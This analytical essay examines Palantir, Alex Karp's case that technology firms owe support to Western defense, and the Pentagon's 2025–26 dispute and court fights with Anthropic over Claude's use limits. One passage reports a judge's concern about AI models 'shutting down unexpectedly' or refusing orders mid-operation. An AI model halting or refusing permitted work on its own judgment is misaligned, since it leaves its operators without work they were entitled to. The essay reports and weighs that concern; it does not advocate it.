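Palantir generally responds to such worries by pointing to AIP's controls. Customers can set what a model may see and do, the software records what the model and its users did, and a person approves important actions. TechForge (2023) reported the company's claim that these features would let militaries use language models in line with ethical principles. The controls are useful, but they mostly address misuse and unauthorized access. An audit record can show investigators that an officer approved a bad strike after three seconds, but it doesn't give the officer more time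 to decide. Palantir also lets each customer decide how strictly to apply the controls.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic wanted to limit how the customer itself could use its model, whereas AIP's permissions let the customer restrict its own staff. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

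By then the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary who handles the department's technology, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and that they could lose access. After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges under each law go to separate courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

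In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic preliminary relief in March 2026 and struck down the first designation on August 27. She wrote that the government could choose another supplier but could not punish a critic. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, notes one of her strongest points, that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would probably not have done if it had really feared sabotage. Lin also blocked a broader order in which Hegseth had told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, as well as President Trump's ban on the company across the federal government.

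On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

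Katsas's worry that software could refuse an order in the middle of a battle is serious. But it is a better argument for dropping Claude from military systems, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, than for calling Claude's maker a security risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by late November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Meanwhile, the second designation stands and restricts contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Because Lin blocked the broader order, the designation does not stop a company like Palantir from offering Claude to its other customers.

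### What the dispute meant for Palantir

The dispute could have hurt Palantir badly. The company doesn't train its own frontier models, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), so it depends on companies it also competes with. In March, Sankar said he still hoped the two sides could "find a way to resolve it", as Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026) reported.

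Palantir replaced Anthropic's model. On September 10, Michael said that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and had finished moving Maven and Palantir's other systems "months ago". In October, Sankar said the change had no operational impact. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and people who build applications on the software choose among them. Users can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its maker can't switch it off later.

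Michael added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He and Sankar both had reason to say that the switch went well, and neither gave test results. A new model makes different mistakes from the old one, so users who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have had to learn the new model's mistakes. "No operational impact" might mean that the Pentagon measured accuracy before and after the switch and found no difference, or only that nothing stopped working.

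Even so, the episode is good evidence for Palantir's view of its business. The Pentagon replaced an "indispensable" model within months and kept the platform around it. Palantir was lucky that several companies had comparable models and accepted the Pentagon's terms. Its position would be weaker if one lab pulled well ahead of the others, or if the labs built their own connections to military data and sold them directly.

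## Karp's case that technology firms owe support to Western defense

Karp was arguing that software companies should work for the military long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He made the case in a letter to investors in August 2020, when Palantir filed to list its shares, and again in a New York Times essay in July 2023. A book followed in 2025, written with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, and in April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary of it on X. Together these texts give an argument with five premises:

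1. The technology industry owes a debt to the country that made it possible. Karp (2023), in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers would do well to understand "that debt, even if it remains unpaid".
2. Adversaries will build military AI whatever the West does. "They will proceed," he wrote in the same essay.
3. Deterrence now depends on software. The atomic age is ending, according to Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief*, and the next era of deterrence will be built on AI.
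4. Elected governments, not engineers, should decide how force is used. Karp implies this more than he states it. In the 2020 letter, quoted by Fortune (2020), he wrote that Silicon Valley does not know more than others about "how society should be organized or what justice requires".
5. The West is worth defending. Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic*, credit it with the modern protection of individual rights against the state.

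Karp and Zamiska conclude that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defense. The last two premises matter because the first three alone would also oblige Chinese engineers to arm Beijing. Those engineers, too, owe their careers to a state that protected them and face rivals who are building weapons.

### Where the views come from

Steinberger attributes Karp's outlook mainly to a sense of vulnerability. Karp told him that a "racially amorphous, far-left Jewish kid" with dyslexia would naturally conclude that he was doomed. In an interview summarized by Spoken Goods, Steinberger said Karp believes he needs a strong rule of law to survive and sees Palantir as protecting a society in which someone like him can prosper.

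Karp's studies in Germany reinforced this fear. He went to Frankfurt to learn why Germany, a pillar of European civilization, had "descended into barbarism", in Steinberger's phrase. Vincent (2025) writes in *All your data belongs to us*, a New Statesman review of the biography, that the resulting dissertation examined how aggression in language binds a community together. It drew on the philosopher Theodor Adorno's study of how postwar Germans used existentialist jargon to hide reactionary politics.

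Steinberger calls Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, "one of the defining events of Karp's career". He told Inskeep, in *New book explores the world of Palantir's CEO*, that Karp had previously seen immigration as an issue that would cost Democrats votes. After the attack, Karp came to see immigration as bad for American Jews, which ultimately led him to support Donald Trump. According to Axios, the campus protests against Israel completed his break with the Democrats. In 2019, Karp had told Steinberger that his biggest fear was fascism. Karp denies that his core beliefs have changed, and told Albergotti that he is "probably a more hardened progressive" than before.

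Steinberger also reports that Karp used to equate the West he wants to defend with liberal democracy but now treats it as a superior culture. Palantir's documents partly support this. In its 2020 filing, according to Tech Monitor, the company described its mission as supporting "Western liberal democracy and its strategic allies". In a 2025 letter to investors, Karp approvingly quoted the political scientist Samuel Huntington's claim that the West rose through "its superiority in applying organised violence", rather than its ideas or values. A year later, the 22 points included a description of some cultures as "dysfunctional and regressive". Yet in the 2025 book, Karp and Zamiska still describe a commitment to liberalism as "firm and uncontroversial", so Karp has added the cultural argument without dropping the older one.

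The older version of the argument, that the West deserves defending because it protects individual rights, is more persuasive because it limits what engineers owe. A Western government that tramples on those rights loses some of its claim to their help. If the West deserves defending as a superior culture instead, that claim holds almost regardless of what the government does.

### Fear and profit as motives

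Someone who grew up afraid may exaggerate a danger or notice it before others do. Judging whether Karp is right therefore requires examining the danger itself rather than his biography.

Palantir's financial interest doesn't make Karp's argument wrong, since a weapon can be necessary even if its maker is greedy. Palantir does profit if governments accept his conclusion, as Forever Wars' *The Tech Oligarch's Republic* points out. In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, Theodore Kim and Shelly Lesher contrast the atomic scientists' sense of duty with the greed they see behind AI. Karp admitted in the 2023 essay that Palantir has a stake in the debate, and the company's refusal to work with China has presumably cost it some sales.

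Karp's motive matters when he asks readers to take his word. He wrote in the essay that Palantir's interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned", but offered little evidence beyond the fact that the company had never worked in Russia. In 2022 he said that "Bad times are incredibly good for Palantir." Bad times are not good for the country, so its interests and Palantir's diverge in at least that respect.

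### What the industry owes

Forever Wars calls it ahistorical to claim that technology firms owe a debt, because Silicon Valley grew up as part of the military-industrial complex. That is a fair complaint about the 22 points, but the newsletter's author admits not having read Karp and Zamiska's book, which covers much of this history. Fairchild built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites, and for a time after the Second World War all of the Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. Thousands of people in the Valley worked on weapons into the 1990s.

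This history is good evidence that the industry benefited from public money. It also shows that the government usually got weapons from Silicon Valley by paying for them.

Forever Wars makes a stronger point when it asks who is supposed to owe the debt. Google's chief executive had no apparent objection to military AI, and the company kept a cloud contract with Israel after leaving Maven. The resistance came from employees. Karp's essay emphasizes the Valley's "fortunes" and "business empires", but most of the engineers he wants to recruit are salaried employees.

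Even if Silicon Valley owes the country something, it doesn't follow that it must build weapons. Karp and Zamiska complain that the Valley neglected medicine and education as well as defense, so by their own standard an engineer who writes good hospital software is meeting the obligation. Engineers also pay taxes, which Congress can spend on arms, so Karp and Zamiska's reply that engineers live under the American security umbrella but bear "none of its costs" is literally false. Nurses and farmers live under the same umbrella, and no one asks them to design weapons.

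A better reply is that these engineers are best able to build the weapons. Their duty then comes from having a scarce skill, like a doctor's duty to help at a car crash, and the debt hardly matters. But the doctor's duty is strong because someone is bleeding and nobody else can help. The strength of the engineers' duty depends on how dangerous the adversaries are and whether the government can find other suppliers.

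### Whether racing makes things safer

China and Russia will very likely build some military AI whatever the United States does. Karp needs the stronger claim that American choices won't affect how far or how fast they go, for which he relies on the history of the atomic bomb. His essay ends with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to explore building one.

The same history can support the opposite lesson. Germany never came close to having the bomb Einstein feared, but nobody could have known that in 1939, so starting the project was reasonable. After the war, however, the United States raced to deploy ever more powerful weapons, and officials ignored Oppenheimer's calls for international collaboration, as Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger* recounts. If each side builds because it expects the other to, predicting that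 "they will proceed" makes it more likely that they will.

Karp gave a more careful version of this argument in March 2026. He said he would favor "very heavy" legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build it, according to Mathews (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. This position should lead him to support an agreement that inspectors could verify, but he called those countries' intentions "a fact", which leaves little reason to seek one. His pessimism has some basis, since inspectors can count missile silos much more easily than they can check what software does.

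Karp's argument against an AI pause is weaker. In 2023 more than 33,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of more advanced AI. Karp called the idea "misguided" and suggested that some of its supporters distrusted the public, but their motives don't determine whether a halt was a good idea. He also answered as if the signatories wanted to stop military software. Maven then relied mainly on image recognition and combining data, so six months without larger language models would hardly have affected it.

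Karp did call for guardrails on AI's ability to connect itself to power grids, air traffic control and defense networks. Much of what Palantir sells connects AI to defense networks, though its products are designed to require a person's approval.

Software clearly makes armies more effective, but it is less certain that it deters anyone. Karp quotes the game theorist Thomas Schelling: "To be coercive, violence has to be anticipated." An enemy can see a missile test, but Karp himself calls AI's capabilities "far less visible" than the bomb's. By Schelling's logic, AI should be a weaker deterrent until someone uses it. Even after the war with Iran demonstrated Maven very publicly, Iran was still attacking American forces months later.

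### Who decides how force is used

Karp's criticism of Google depends on the premise about elected governments. In the 2020 letter, quoted by Quartz, he asked whether society should "outsource the adjudication" of its largest moral questions to a small group of engineers. He was angry that Google had left Maven and asked Steinberger whether people without "a significant commitment to human rights" should shape the world order. His co-founder Peter Thiel had gone further, calling Google's work with China "potentially treasonous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* (2020).

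Engineers who refuse to build a weapon haven't decided how the government uses force. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven, which suggests that the protest achieved less than the protesters hoped and did less harm than Karp feared. A refusal can block the government only when nobody else can do the work. Palantir's ambitions make that more likely. *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020) reports that the company told investors in 2020 it wanted to become "the default operating system across the U.S. government".

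Palantir also makes moral judgments when it turns customers away, and its leaders, like Google's engineers, are unelected. Karp wrote that the company had "chosen sides". Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, answered in MarketWatch that police and intelligence agencies are not on a different side from the American public.

Deference is hardest to defend when a government breaks the law. An election gives officials authority only within the law, so a company that helps them break it can't claim to be deferring to democracy. Palantir foresaw something like this when it warned investors in its filing that its customers' values "may evolve in a manner inconsistent with our mission", according to The Verge. Albergotti reports Karp's answer that the software keeps an audit trail and that voters or a later administration will hold officials to account. That accountability comes too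 late for someone the government has wrongly deported or killed.

### Israel

After October 7, Palantir signed a strategic partnership with the Israeli military, and in 2024 it held a board meeting in Tel Aviv. Its software helped Israel rescue hostages, target Hezbollah and repel Iranian missiles, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Karp's Quest to Save the Shire*. Karp replied "Mostly terrorists, that's true" when a heckler told him that his technology killed Palestinians.

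Silicon Valley's debt to the United States supports Palantir's work for Israel only because Israel is an American ally, so Karp's case for that work must rest mostly on the belief that the West is worth defending. His premise that companies should defer to elected governments applies to Israel, but so does the problem of whether the government is acting lawfully. Critics accuse Israel of genocide in Gaza and Palantir of assisting it. Palantir rejects the accusation and cites its commitment to human rights.

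Karp's argument needs a standard for judging when an ally has gone too far and a weapons supplier should stop its support, and he has not publicly offered one. Steinberger reports that Karp was privately furious with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu over the security lapses before the attack, not over the conduct of the war after it. Karp wrote in 2020 that Palantir stands by its partners "when it is convenient, and when it is not" (quoted in Murrell, 2020, *Palantir Has Only Unicorn Scorn for Fellow Travelers*). He has kept that promise to Israel despite consequences that included staff resignations.

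### The former employees' letter

In May 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter condemning the company's work for the Trump administration and saying it had violated the principles they joined to serve. KPBS's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that they included engineers, managers and a member of the privacy and civil liberties team. Weeks earlier, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements.

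They did not reject Karp's whole case, and his own premises would support one of their complaints, that the administration had sidelined Ukraine. They thought the danger to democracy now came from the government Palantir was helping. A former employee made the same point in WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They’re the Bad Guys*, saying of government abuses, "We seem to be enabling them."

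Thirteen out of about 4,000 employees is a poor measure of opinion, because Palantir asks most departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and many of them still own its stock.

Karp had already answered uneasy workers in January 2023, when he said of those who disagreed with Palantir's mission, "Bless you. Don't work here" (Fortune, 2023). This answer respects their consciences but weakens the obligation he describes, because an engineer can apparently meet it by working somewhere else. He could reply that Google's protesters stayed in their jobs and changed what the whole company did, but that is a complaint about their tactics and still leaves them free to refuse the work.

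### What Karp said about Anthropic

Karp's comments on Anthropic's limits show that, for domestic uses of AI, he would let technology companies settle some of the moral questions he had told them in 2020 to leave alone. He told Mathews that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI against foreign enemies. But he was "totally in favor" of limits for domestic agencies, and thought Silicon Valley should form a consortium and impose them itself.

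Karp justified the distinction by saying that the military uses the products against "someone who's trying to kill our service members". The children at the school in Minab were not trying to kill service members, and an elected government ordered that strike.

Karp also said there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use the models domestically. If so, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not have blocked anything the Pentagon planned to do. The department could still coherently object to any supplier writing rules for it, but then the dispute over that clause was about authority and had little to do with the country's safety.

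The ban on fully autonomous weapons is a better test because it could have limited what the military did. Jack Shanahan, who was at the center of Project Maven during the Google dispute, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", according to Mexico Business News. He was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google. His objection fits Karp's premises, because Karp grants that engineers know more than most people about software, and whether a model is reliable enough to fire a weapon is partly a software question.

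At a conference that month, Karp argued more crudely that if the industry took away white-collar jobs and also "screw[ed] the military", the government would nationalize its technology. He may be right, but that gives companies a reason to be afraid, not to think the Pentagon is right. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, notes that Palantir had its own reason to want the dispute settled, since its platform relied on Claude.

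### Steinberger's judgment and the reviewers'

When Inskeep asked whether he trusts Karp, Steinberger called it "the million-dollar question". He said the question is in one sense whether to trust Palantir's clients, since they control the software. But he added that this answer "kind of absolves Palantir of any responsibility", and that it was an open question whether Karp has red lines. He told Rogin and Corkery that Karp's pitch on privacy over two decades amounted to "trust me", and that there had been instances of abuse.

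Steinberger is right not to treat the clients' control as decisive. Palantir chooses its customers, trains them and updates the product while they use it, so it shares responsibility for uses it knows about and could stop supporting. He also told Zeteo's *Meet the Man Making War Popular Again* that the technology has become so indispensable that a future administration could not get rid of Palantir even if it wanted to. If he is right, elections are a weaker check than Karp suggests, because voters could still change how the government uses the software but not its dependence on Palantir.

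Reviewers disagree mostly about Karp's politics. In the Washington Free Beacon, Michael Rosen argues that what Steinberger sees as Karp's faults are his greatest strengths, above all his support for Israel. Rosen says Steinberger treats that support as a "mortal sin", but the passages Rosen quotes don't show this. In them, Steinberger describes October 7 as a turning point for Karp and leaves the reader to judge.

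Vincent makes the opposite complaint, that Steinberger is too easy on Karp. He finds the epilogue, in which the two men discuss the protests and resignations over Israel, "far from satisfying" and mostly paraphrased, though he blames this partly on the book's timing. He also calls Palantir's defense that it merely provides tools "disingenuous", because officials who can't evaluate the data themselves will rely on the software's output. This objection is stronger than his remarks about Karp's character, and it would hold even if Karp were entirely sincere. Rosen answers the worry about misuse by pointing to Palantir's privacy staff and its refusal to work with Russia or China. Neither reviewer reports Karp naming anything he would refuse to do for the US or Israeli government.
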